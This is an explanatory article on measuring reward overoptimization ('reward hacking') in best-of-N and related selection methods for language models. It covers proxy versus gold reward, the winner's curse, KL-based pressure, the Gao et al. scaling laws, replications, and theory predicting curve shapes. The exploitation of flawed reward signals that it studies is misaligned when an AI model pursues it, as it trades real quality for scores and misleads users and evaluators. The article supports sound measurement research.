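# Measuring and reporting overoptimization curves for inference-time selection methods

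## What an overoptimization curve measures

Best-of-N sampling (BoN) is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model generates N answers to the same prompt, a second program scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Procedures that sample several answers from a fixed model and return one of them based on a score are called selection methods, and BoN is the simplest. The score usually comes from a reward model, which is trained on human preferences to predict how good an answer is, or from a verifier, which checks whether an answer looks correct. Both make mistakes, and a larger N gives BoN more chances to return an answer that the scorer overrates. As N grows, the quality of the returned answers can therefore level off or fall even while their scores keep rising.

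An overoptimization curve plots that process, with optimization pressure on the horizontal axis and the quality of the returned answers, on some independent measure, on the vertical axis. Optimization pressure is how strongly selection favors high scores, and N is the simplest measure of it. Ideally, the plot also shows the returned answers' average score.

### One prompt, four answers

In an invented example, the prompt is "A train leaves at 14:50 and arrives at 17:15. How many minutes does the journey take?" The correct answer is 145. The model writes four answers, and the scorer rates each between 0 and 1.

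| Answer | What the model wrote | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 265 minutes (subtracts 1450 from 1715) | 0.2 | No |
| B | 225 minutes (misreads 2 h 25 min) | 0.4 | No |
| C | 145 minutes | 0.7 | Yes |
| D | 180 minutes (tidy working, but omits the last step) | 0.9 | No |

BoN with N = 4 returns D, which is wrong. The scorer is reasonably good, since it ranks the correct answer above two of the three wrong ones. Its one serious mistake is ranking D first, and BoN returns only the top-ranked answer.

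The same four answers also give results for smaller N. A fixed set of answers reused in this way is called a pool. With N = 1, each answer is equally likely to be returned, so the returned answer is correct 25% of the time. With N = 2, there are six possible pairs. C is returned from two of them, B from one and D from three, so the returned answer is correct a third of the time. With N = 3, there are four possible trios, and C is returned only from the one that leaves out D, so the returned answer is correct 25% of the time.

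| | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the returned answer | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Chance that it is correct | 25% | 33% | 25% | 0% |

This is a tiny overoptimization curve. The score rises at every step, while correctness improves once and then drops sharply. Published curves average over many prompts, so a curve that rises overall can still contain prompts like this one.

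### Proxy reward, gold reward and true quality

The proxy reward is the score used to select an answer. The gold reward is the measure used to evaluate the selected answer afterwards, and it must play no part in the selection. In the train example, the proxy reward is the number between 0 and 1, and the gold reward is the correctness label.

Both rewards stand in for true quality, meaning whatever the user actually wanted. Some papers, including *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025), treat gold reward and true quality as the same thing. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) argues for keeping them apart because true reward is an idealization, and says a study should state what its independent evaluation measures. This matters because gold rewards vary widely between studies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*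 (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges, while *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) gave credit only for a correct final answer.

A robotics experiment illustrates the layers. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model propose up to 75 short action sequences for a simulated robot arm. They scored the sequences in a physics simulator with deliberately added errors and picked the best one. This score was the proxy reward. They then rescored the chosen sequence in the same simulator without the errors to get the gold reward. They also recorded whether the arm finished the whole task without breaking a safety rule. The gold reward covers only five control steps, whereas a task can run to 200, so even the error-free score is a stand-in for what the arm's owner would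 care about.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

Khalaf and colleagues explain the problem with BoN through the winner's curse, a term from auctions. The bidder with the highest estimate of an item's worth wins, and that estimate is typically too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect for decisions in general, where the option that looks best turns out worse than estimated on average, even if each estimate is unbiased.

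The chosen option has the highest score, so it scores at least as high as the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate (score minus true value) is therefore at least as large as the truly best option's overestimate, which averages zero. So the chosen option's overestimate averages zero or more, and generally more than zero when scores are noisy.

The size of the overestimate depends on the number of options. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for equally good options with independent, normally distributed errors. The average overestimate is 0.56 standard deviations of the error for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. For sixteen it is 1.77, according to *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026). The overestimate is largest when the options are equally good. For three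 options, it drops from 0.85 to 0.54 if their true values are one standard deviation apart. (Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper printed 0.22 for this case, which their 2007 correction replaced.) Shared errors also do less harm. If a scorer overrates every answer to a prompt by the same amount, the ranking does not change, so BoN returns the same answer.

A scorer can overestimate the answers it selects even while their true quality rises. Suppose that true quality varies between answers with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and that the scorer adds independent normal noise of the same size. By Hu and Tang's formula, the best-scoring of four answers then has an expected score of 1.46, of which half is true quality and half is noise. For the best of sixteen, the expected score is 2.50, split the same way. The gap between proxy and gold reward has grown from 0.73 to 1.25, but gold reward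 has grown by the same amount. The winner's curse predicts a widening gap for almost any noisy scorer. For gold reward to fall, the scorer has to give its highest scores disproportionately to poor answers.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that at N = 64, about half of BoN's selections come from the top 1% of the model's answers, as ranked by the proxy. A scorer can therefore be accurate on nearly all answers and still make BoN worse. The usual accuracy statistics for reward models would barely reflect this problem because they average over the whole range.

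### The familiar curve and other shapes

In the familiar overoptimization curve, proxy reward keeps rising while gold reward rises, peaks and then falls. Overoptimization is the fall in gold reward while proxy reward is still rising, which many papers call reward hacking. Khalaf and colleagues call the point where the fall begins the hacking threshold.

Khalaf and colleagues list three other possible shapes: gold reward can improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline first and recover later. The shape depends largely on the scorer's errors among its highest scores.

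Real measurements are mixed. On one task in the robotics experiment, placing a frying pan, increasing N from 5 to 75 raised the average proxy reward from 0.119 to 0.196, while the gold reward of the same actions fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The arm almost never completed the task at any N, so there was no early gain for a larger N to reverse. The effect was milder across all 60 test cases. The share of runs that finished safely rose from 43.8% at N = 1 to 47.0% at N = 75 with the faulty simulators, compared with 49.8% with an error-free one. The steep declines that Khattar and colleagues report come from tasks they chose because the effect was stronger there.

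Other work also suggests that clear declines are less common than usually assumed. Gui and colleagues found that such failures were rare in the real answer pools they examined and occurred only in code generation. For image generators, *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) reports a BoN curve, averaged over 398 prompts, that was still rising at N = 32. The curve for one subset of prompts peaked at N = 20 and was 0.6 points lower by N = 32.

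The term "reward hacking" also has more than one definition, so a method can resist it under one definition but not another. Khalaf and colleagues require gold reward to fall. Khattar and colleagues also count cases where gold reward fails to rise with the proxy. Wahi treats a fall as a useful warning sign but not a full definition, because a flaw in the scorer may already do damage at N = 1.

### How hard selection pushes

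N is easy to report but hard to compare across methods. The usual alternative is KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the model's own. Its unit is the nat, which simply means that the logarithms are natural ones. For BoN the standard formula is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

We can derive the formula for the KL divergence by ranking all the model's possible answers by proxy reward and giving each a position u between 0 (lowest) and 1 (highest). A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in this range. All N draws land below u with probability u^N, so the position of the highest has density N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the selected answers, which equals log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/N, so the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N.

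| N | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 64 | 3.17 |
| 512 | 5.24 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

Pressure on this scale grows slowly with N. Once N is large, each doubling of N adds about 0.69 nats, and going from 512 answers to 60,000 less than doubles the total.

The formula depends only on N, not on the model or the scorer, so plotting a BoN curve against it only relabels the N axis. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound and can exceed the true divergence. The bound is close when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice among its N samples. If the model has only two possible answers, both equally likely, the true divergence is at most 0.69 nats for any N, but the formula gives 3.17 nats at N = 64.

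For other selection methods, N alone can be a misleading measure of optimization pressure. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced soft best-of-N, which draws N answers and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(score/λ). A λ near zero reproduces BoN, and a very large λ amounts to a uniform choice. Khalaf and colleagues multiply by λ instead of dividing, which reverses the two ends. With a large λ, soft best-of-N at N = 512 may optimize the proxy less than BoN does at N = 8, so comparing the two at equal N would make the soft version look robust simply because it selects less strongly. The average proxy reward that each method attains is a third way to express pressure, and it would reveal this difference.

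### Peak, final and tuned

Papers often reduce a curve to a few numbers. When gold reward is the share of correct answers, peak accuracy is the highest value at any N tested, final accuracy is the value at the largest N tested, and degradation is peak accuracy minus final accuracy. Yu and colleagues report all three for a method they call caution, which lowers the score of answers that are unusual inputs for the reward model. The results below are for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, with N up to 512.

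| Test set | Score used to select | Peak (%) | Final (%) | Degradation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 7.7 |
| GSM8K | Caution penalty only | 81.3 | 80.3 | 1.0 |
| GSM8K | Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 1.5 |
| BigBench-Hard | Reward model | 17.3 | 1.7 | 15.6 |
| BigBench-Hard | Caution penalty only | 22.9 | 22.1 | 0.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | Both | 18.5 | 11.0 | 7.5 |

(Some degradation figures differ by 0.1 from the subtraction, presumably because of rounding.)

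Degradation needs to be reported alongside peak and final accuracy. A method that ignored the scores and returned a random answer would have an expected degradation of zero, but it would be useless. Final accuracy depends on the largest N the researchers tested, since a larger N gives an unreliable scorer more opportunities to fail. Peak accuracy tends to be overestimated because it is the highest of several noisy measurements, and a user could only obtain it by knowing the right N beforehand.

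Tuned N addresses that last problem. The researcher chooses N on validation prompts, then measures accuracy at that N on separate test prompts. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes HedgeTune, the tuning method of Khalaf and colleagues, as using validation data in this way. The choice of baseline can change a conclusion considerably. At N = 512 on GSM8K, the combined score beats the plain reward model by 9.6 points. The difference between their peaks is 3.3 points, which is probably closer to the gain for a user who had already tuned N for ordinary BoN.

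Suppose a research team publishes a curve in which ordinary BoN declines and a new method stays level up to N = 512, and concludes that the method resists reward hacking. The method may have avoided the scorer's errors. It may also have selected so weakly that its proxy reward hardly rose, or its decline may begin at N = 2,000. The gold reward could share some of the proxy's errors, and with few prompts, noise could hide a real drop of two points. To support its conclusion, the team needs measurements that rule out these other explanations.

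## What scaling-law studies have found about proxy and gold reward

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates a result to the resources used to produce it, such as the number of samples, model size or the amount of training data. With a reliable scaling law for overoptimization, a research team could predict how large N must be before gold reward visibly falls. Gao and colleagues published the best-known one in 2022. Several later studies copied their set-up, so knowing its details also helps in interpreting those studies' curves.

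### A reward model in place of human judges

Fitting a curve takes many measurements, and each point needs many judgments because neighboring points differ by small amounts. Human judgments on that scale were too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the judge and defined its score as the gold reward. The model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project on training language models with human feedback.

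A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts. The gold model scored both answers in each pair, and the researchers always labeled the higher-scoring one as preferred. They kept 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then ran BoN with each proxy and scored the selected answers with the gold model.

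They shifted the scores so that the language model's unselected answers averaged zero, and scaled the gold reward to a standard deviation of 1. A gold reward of 0.5 therefore means half a standard deviation better than the average unselected answer. They left out two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters because these were barely better than chance and did not fit the trend, so the results cover only proxies that had learned something useful.

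### The formula and its peak

For BoN, average gold reward followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd), where d = √KL.

KL here is the standard best-of-N value, so d depends only on N. α is the curve's initial slope, and β determines how strongly the curve bends downward. Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to the proxy's failures on answers unlike those in its training data.

They chose this formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats. It then predicted gold rewards well in a new experiment up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. That is stronger evidence than a close fit to existing data, although the new experiment used the same kind of prompts and the same gold model. Reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, needed a different formula, d(α − β log d). It also used far more KL than BoN for a similar gain, so the coefficients of the two formulas are not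 comparable.

To find the peak, we can multiply out the BoN formula to get αd − βd². Its slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at

d* = α/(2β).

Substituting this back gives the height of the peak:

R(d*) = α²/(2β) − α²/(4β) = α²/(4β).

The paper's caption to a plot of predicted maximum scores gives α/(2β), which is the peak's position, not its height. Beyond the peak, gold reward falls back to zero at d = α/β, where selected answers are no better than unselected ones.

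Suppose, for illustration, that α = 1 and β = 0.2. The peak is then at d = 2.5, which corresponds to an N of about 1,400.

| N | KL (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 128 | 3.86 | 1.96 | 1.19 |
| 512 | 5.24 | 2.29 | 1.24 |
| about 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 12,500 | 8.43 | 2.90 | 1.22 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Gold reward would seem to plateau in a sweep that ended at N = 512, because it rises by only 0.05 between N = 128 and N = 512 and those points show no sign that it will soon fall. The fall is gradual. Gold reward stays within 0.02 of its peak from about N = 320 to N = 7,600, and at N = 60,000 it is 7% below its peak. It would return to zero at about 200 billion samples per prompt.

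The peak's position is very sensitive to the coefficients. When N is large, the peak is at roughly N = exp(1 + α²/(4β²)). With α still at 1, raising β from 0.2 to 0.25 moves the peak from about 1,400 samples to about 150, and lowering it to 0.15 moves the peak to about 180,000. A reported peak therefore applies to one combination of proxy, gold reward and prompts, and a modest change in the proxy could move it outside the range a team can test.

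Fitting this formula also cannot show that a curve falls. Any positive β implies a peak somewhere, so a fit to a curve that only levels off will still predict a decline. The formula has no lower limit, so if the gold reward is accuracy, it will eventually predict a negative share of correct answers.

Gao and colleagues did not find a satisfactory formula for proxy reward. The scores looked roughly linear in d but curved slightly, and fits to the early part of the curve underestimated proxy reward at higher KL. A team that wants to know the gap between proxy and gold reward therefore has to measure both.

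### What changes the curve

Larger proxies were less prone to overoptimization. With the language model fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the training set at 90,000 comparisons, α and β changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with proxy size, and β decreased as the proxy grew. Gao and colleagues could therefore predict the peak gold reward for a proxy of a given size.

More training data also raised gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but α and β showed no similarly clear trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. After training on 2,000 comparisons, the average validation loss (a measure of prediction error) across proxy sizes was 0.686, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. Four passes through the same 2,000 lowered the loss only to 0.684 and did not improve gold reward, whereas 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.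 Larger proxies did not need much less data than small ones to pass the 2,000-comparison threshold, although Gao and colleagues note that this conflicts with some of their other internal findings.

The size of the language model mattered less than the researchers expected. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, because its answers were better to start with. But gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same, although a more capable model might have been expected to find the proxy's weaknesses sooner. If the result holds more widely, a team could use a small language model to find roughly where the peak lies before sampling from a larger one, but two model sizes are thin evidence for that.

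Gao and colleagues also hypothesized that two proxies with equal validation loss would be equally robust to selection, regardless of their size and training data. They describe their evidence as weak, and later results are evidence against the hypothesis.

### Replications with other models and labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with openly available models before testing combinations of reward models as a remedy. The language model had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion, and the gold model had 7 billion. They sampled up to N = 12,500 answers per prompt, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring these answers for 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on A100 GPUs.

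Gold reward varied with proxy size and training data much as it had in the original study. But Coste and colleagues found the fall in gold reward difficult to observe in their range of N, so they trained the proxies for this comparison on data in which 25% of the labels were wrong, a rate they chose because human annotators often disagree about that much. The replication therefore supports the general pattern, but the original study found the fall using labels without errors.

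The limited range may explain part of the difference. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, a sweep ending at N = 12,500 would show gold reward falling only 0.03 from its peak. Label errors make the proxy worse, which would tend to make gold reward peak at a smaller N and decline more steeply afterward.

Coste and colleagues also trained several proxies with 44 million parameters on the same error-free data, changing only the random seed. The proxy with the highest validation loss showed no overoptimization, while others with lower losses did. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) similarly reports that reward models with similar accuracy can lead to different results when a language model is optimized against them. A good validation score therefore does not replace measuring the overoptimization curve, and a curve from a single proxy may partly reflect its random seed.

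In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also found the hump outside BoN, in language models trained directly on preferences without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's judgments as the gold reward.

Results vary more when the gold reward is whether the final answer is correct. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* covers 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, mostly from mathematics and programming, with 10,000 stored answers for each. When reward models selected the answers, accuracy rose slowly, leveled off or fell, depending on the setting. Falls were particularly common with one of the six reward models, RAMO-Llama3.1-8B. The hump that Gao and colleagues found is therefore one of several possible results, even among highly rated reward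 models.

### How the peak grows with training data

Gao and colleagues left open how much the peak gold reward rises with more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied this with larger models in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. The training data came from 1,000 prompts with 300 pairs of answers each, and they varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. They tested each proxy on 128 other prompts with 8,192 answers each and recorded the highest average gold reward it reached at any N they tested.

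Their theory treats the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Two limits then apply to the average gain from selection:

- A method that moves the distribution of answers by K nats can gain at most σ√(2K). This is a straight line in d, like the start of the curve that Gao and colleagues measured.
- M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and only a fraction p of them are relevant to a given prompt. The best of m normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log m) on average, so the data can support a gain of roughly σ√(2 log(2pM)). The exact bound has 1 + 2pM inside the logarithm.

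Past a certain point, drawing more samples cannot make up for a shortage of comparisons. The theory therefore predicts that the peak grows very slowly, as √log M. It sets an upper limit on gold reward but does not by itself predict a fall after the peak.

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the observed peak to each of four functions of M, using ten proxies per setting. The table gives the R² of each fit, where 1 is a perfect fit. "Noisy" means they drew the preference labels at random, with probabilities based on the difference in gold reward. As a result, about a third of the labels differed from the error-free ones. "Tilting" replaces BoN with a weighted average over all 8,192 answers, with weights that grow exponentially with proxy reward.

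| Proxy, labels and method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, error-free, BoN | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy, BoN | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy, BoN | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, error-free, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

These results are strong evidence against growth in proportion to M or √M. They distinguish much less clearly between √log M and log M, because log M fits almost as well in several settings and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. However, statistical tests favored √log M for the two larger proxies with error-free labels.

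The near tie is unsurprising because the two functions have almost the same shape over this range. Plotting one against the other for ten evenly spaced models gives a nearly straight line, with an R² of about 0.998. Much larger datasets would distinguish them. Going from 300,000 to 30 million comparisons should add about 59% of the gain seen between 600 and 300,000 if √log M is right, and about 74% if log M is right.

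Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covers two prompts and the largest covers 1,000. The benefit could therefore come from more comparisons, more varied prompts or both. A team that collected more comparisons on the same prompts might gain less.

The fitted quantity is the observed peak over a grid of N values, and observed peaks tend to be too high. It can also be too low if gold reward was still rising at N = 8,192, because the recorded peak is then just the last point. A good fit also does not confirm the theory behind it. On the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, gold rewards were skewed toward low values instead of normally distributed.

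The smooth fit shows little sign of a threshold near 2,000 comparisons, but only two or three of the ten models were trained on so few. The models, prompts and method of collecting pairs also differed from those in the 2022 study, so the threshold may be specific to the 2022 setup.

### Synthetic gold and human judgment

In both scaling-law studies, the gold model is correct by definition, but its scores can differ from human judgment. Gao and colleagues give an example of this in which the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and the proxy had 12 million parameters.

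| N | Selected answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rambling text about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The usual answer is a sponge. The gold model gives it a high score, but gives the pothole a higher one. Judged by the measured curve, N = 30,000 is better than N = 10 on this prompt, though most people would disagree. The gold reward also goes up and down several times, which is normal for a single prompt.

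Gao and colleagues warn that their setting might not transfer to the real world because reward models may be correlated with one another. If the proxy and the gold model both overrate the same poor answers, gold reward will keep rising as selection finds more of them. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that optimizing against one reward model does not necessarily improve the score from another trained on the same data, so a second model can expose some errors. They also found flaws that all the reward models in a group shared, and a gold model with the same flaws would not expose them.

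The most direct evidence on human judgment comes from Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*. They paid crowdworkers to compare pairs of answers and trained a proxy on the results. For the gold reward, they used other crowdworker comparisons to measure how often people preferred the optimized answers to those of an older OpenAI model. As BoN and two training methods pushed proxy reward higher, this share rose and then fell, so the fall is not just a result of using a reward model as the judge.

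Measured quality did not fall when a single GPT-4 prompt supplied both the training labels and the final judgments. That prompt agreed with human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other (65% against 66%), but its judgments were much more consistent from one occasion to the next. The fall returned when Dubois and colleagues used 13 different simulated annotators and reversed 25% of the training labels at random. They suggest that inconsistent labels produce a worse proxy, which fits with Coste and colleagues' difficulty observing a fall with clean labels. An AI judge can therefore match people well on individual comparisons but still produce a curve with a different shape from theirs.

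This human evidence supports the general pattern but not the formula. Dubois and colleagues did not estimate α or β from human judgments, and the two human results they print for BoN are nearly equal, at 51% for N = 16 and 50.7% for N = 1,024. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Aouad and colleagues tested whether a peak measured with a gold model falls at the same N for people. Cost is a large part of the reason. Dubois and colleagues paid $242 to evaluate one model on 805 instructions, and the result had a standard error of nearly 2 points. At that sample size, a fall of 2 points between two values of N could easily be noise, so locating the peak with human judgments would require many more of them at every N.

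## Which curve shapes to expect and why

Whether gold reward rises, falls or changes direction as N grows depends more on the kind of mistakes a scorer makes than on their size. Gold reward can rise at every N with a very noisy scorer and fall sharply with a fairly accurate one.

### Errors that slow the gain but never reverse it

In the simplest model of an imperfect scorer, the proxy reward P is the gold reward G plus noise Z, and the noise is unrelated to the answer's quality. If G and Z are both normally distributed, Gao and colleagues show that answers with proxy reward p have an average gold reward of

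E[G | P = p] = E[G] + (p − E[G] − E[Z]) × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(Z)),

where E stands for an average and Var for a variance. The fraction at the end is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from real differences in quality. It is 1/2 when quality and noise vary equally, which gives the even split in Hu and Tang's figures. If the noise has nine times the variance of quality, each extra point of proxy reward brings only a tenth of a point of gold reward. The fraction is never negative, so a larger N, which raises the expected proxy reward, also raises the expected gold reward.

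The curves in the 2022 study did fall, so independent normal noise cannot fully explain them. Gao and colleagues mainly blame the proxy's failures on unfamiliar answers, which violate the independence assumption. For example, a proxy might learn from its training data that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

A large proxy error can also be harmless. In Wahi's example, the proxy equals gold reward plus a constant, so it still ranks answers perfectly and BoN cannot lower expected gold reward. The same is true of any transformation that preserves the order of the scores, such as doubling them.

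### How the ranking determines the curve

Since only the ranking matters, one function describes everything about a scorer that affects BoN. Let Q(u) be the average gold reward at position u in the proxy ranking, where u runs from 0 to 1 as in the derivation of the KL formula. Weighting Q by the density of the selected answer's position gives BoN's expected gold reward:

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du.

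Gui and colleagues also derive the effect of one more sample:

V(N+1) − V(N) = ∫ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u).

A new answer changes the result only if it outscores the current best. The selected position then jumps upward, and gold reward changes by the net change in Q between the old position and the new one. A position u lies inside the jump if the first N answers all rank below it (probability u^N) and the new one ranks above it (probability 1 − u). The product of these probabilities is largest at u = N/(N+1). The change in expected gold reward from 9 samples to 10 therefore depends mostly on the slope of Q around the 90th percentile, and the change from 99 to 100 depends mostly on the slope around the 99th.

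The BoN curve rises throughout if Q does, but gold reward eventually falls if Q falls near the top. Gui and colleagues prove that the BoN curve can have fewer turning points than Q but never more.

One of their experiments shows the connection on real answers. They took 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and scored them using a reward model, Tulu-3 8B, with and without the question in its input. With the question, accuracy peaked at N = 64 and had no statistically clear fall by N = 256. Without it, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and then fell by 6.0 points. The top 1% of answers by score were correct 5.4 points more often than average when the model received the question, and 3.1 points less often when it didn't. The missing question may not have caused the fall, because removing it also changed the format of the input, and hiding the question while keeping the format produced no clear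 fall.

### At most one turning point

Khalaf and colleagues call their main theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". It covers selection methods with a single setting that controls optimization pressure, such as N in BoN, and it has two conditions:

- For any two settings, the stronger one must favor high-scoring answers. The ratio of an answer's probability under the stronger setting to its probability under the weaker one must increase with proxy reward.
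- The same must hold for very small changes. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the setting must increase with proxy reward.

BoN meets both conditions. For sample sizes N₁ < N₂, the ratio is (N₂/N₁)·u^(N₂−N₁) and the derivative is 1/N + log u, both of which increase with u. As long as gold reward is bounded and non-negative, the theorem implies that expected gold reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. That leaves the four shapes already described, which the paper calls regimes and names as follows.

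| Name in the paper | Gold reward as N grows |
|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises throughout |
| Reward hacking | Rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | Falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Falls throughout |

The theorem's title is misleading because "inevitability" here means only that the curve turns at most once. A perfect proxy satisfies every condition and produces a curve that only rises, and the theorem does not imply that every imperfect proxy will eventually cause a decline.

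Even the limit of one turning point holds only under an extra condition. Suppose an answer is correct if its proxy rank is between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and wrong otherwise. BoN's accuracy is then 0.9^N − 0.5^N + 1 − 0.999^N.

| N | 1 | 3 | 50 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 61% | 5% | 63% |

This curve turns twice, although the gold reward is bounded and the selection method is ordinary BoN. The error is in the proof, which applies a theorem about sign changes to a function that changes with N. Gui and colleagues show that the BoN curve has at most one turning point if Q does, which is the condition the proof lacks. HedgeTune searches for a single turning point, so on a curve with two it could settle on the wrong one.

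Khalaf and colleagues also give a rule for telling the regimes apart, based on the slope of gold reward at the lowest and highest proxy scores. The slope at the top determines the curve's direction at very large N, but the slope at the bottom does not determine how the curve starts, because the change from N = 1 to N = 2 depends mostly on the middle of the ranking. For example, if gold reward rises from 0.5 to 0.6 over the lowest tenth of the ranking and then falls steadily to zero, the curve should rise at first under the rule. Instead, expected gold reward drops from about 0.33 at N = 1 to about 0.22 at N = 2.

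At least two of the regimes occur with real reward models. In tests with up to 32 answers per programming problem, Gui and colleagues found that accuracy with Eurus-RM-7B peaked at N = 2 and then fell by 5.9 points. With Starling-7B, accuracy fell from the start and ended 16.5 points lower. This second curve has no peak, so checking only for peaks would miss the larger drop.

### Averages over prompts

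The limit of one turning point applies to a single ranking, normally of the answers to one prompt, while published curves average over many prompts. If gold reward rises on every prompt, the average rises too. But an average of curves that each peak once can have several peaks, as Gui and colleagues note.

For example, suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard. The correct answers rank between the 50th and 90th percentiles on easy prompts and between the 99th and 99.99th on hard ones.

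| N | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1% | 20% |
| 3 | 60% | 3% | 32% |
| 25 | 7% | 22% | 15% |
| 500 | 0% | 94% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 37% | 18% |

The average curve has two peaks, although each group's curve has only one. A team that stopped at N = 25 would report a standard case of overoptimization and miss the higher peak near N = 500. Averaging can also hide turning points, because gains on some prompts can cancel losses on others, so it helps to report per-prompt results as well. The same mathematics applies to the average curve if we replace Q with its average over prompts, so a turn in the average curve requires a turn in the average Q.

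### Competition between correct and incorrect answers

When every answer is either right or wrong, there is a more concrete way to predict the shape. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* treats BoN as a contest between two groups:

1. If the model answers correctly with probability p, then N samples contain about Np correct answers and N(1 − p) incorrect ones.
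2. BoN succeeds exactly when the highest-scored correct answer beats the highest-scored incorrect answer.
3. As N grows, both of these top scores come from further out in the upper tails of their distributions, so the contest depends increasingly on the tails.

The highest of m scores drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ√(2 log m). As m grows, the μ term stays fixed while the σ term keeps growing. The group with the higher mean therefore has the advantage at small N, but the group with the larger spread overtakes it at large enough N, however large the gap between their means.

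Accuracy improves from N = 1 to N = 2 if a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. For normally distributed scores, this means correct answers have the higher mean. Combining the curve's initial direction with the final winner gives four phases, which match the four regimes of Khalaf and colleagues. The last column gives the share of real cases in each phase, calculated from the proportions their paper reports.

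| Higher mean score | Larger spread | Predicted accuracy | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Rises towards 100% | 18.1% |
| Correct | Incorrect | Rises, then falls towards 0% | 70.8% |
| Incorrect | Correct | Falls, then rises towards 100% | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | Falls towards 0% | 9.7% |

If scores are Gaussian, the condition for reward hacking is that correct answers have a higher mean score than wrong ones (μc > μw) but wrong answers have a larger standard deviation (σw > σc). This is consistent with the regression argument, which assumes that scores are equally noisy for good and bad answers. Here wrong answers have noisier scores, so they receive a disproportionate share of the very highest scores.

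#### When the wrong answers catch up

To estimate when the two top scores meet, we can set μc + σc√(2 log n) equal to μw + σw√(2 log n) and solve for n:

n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

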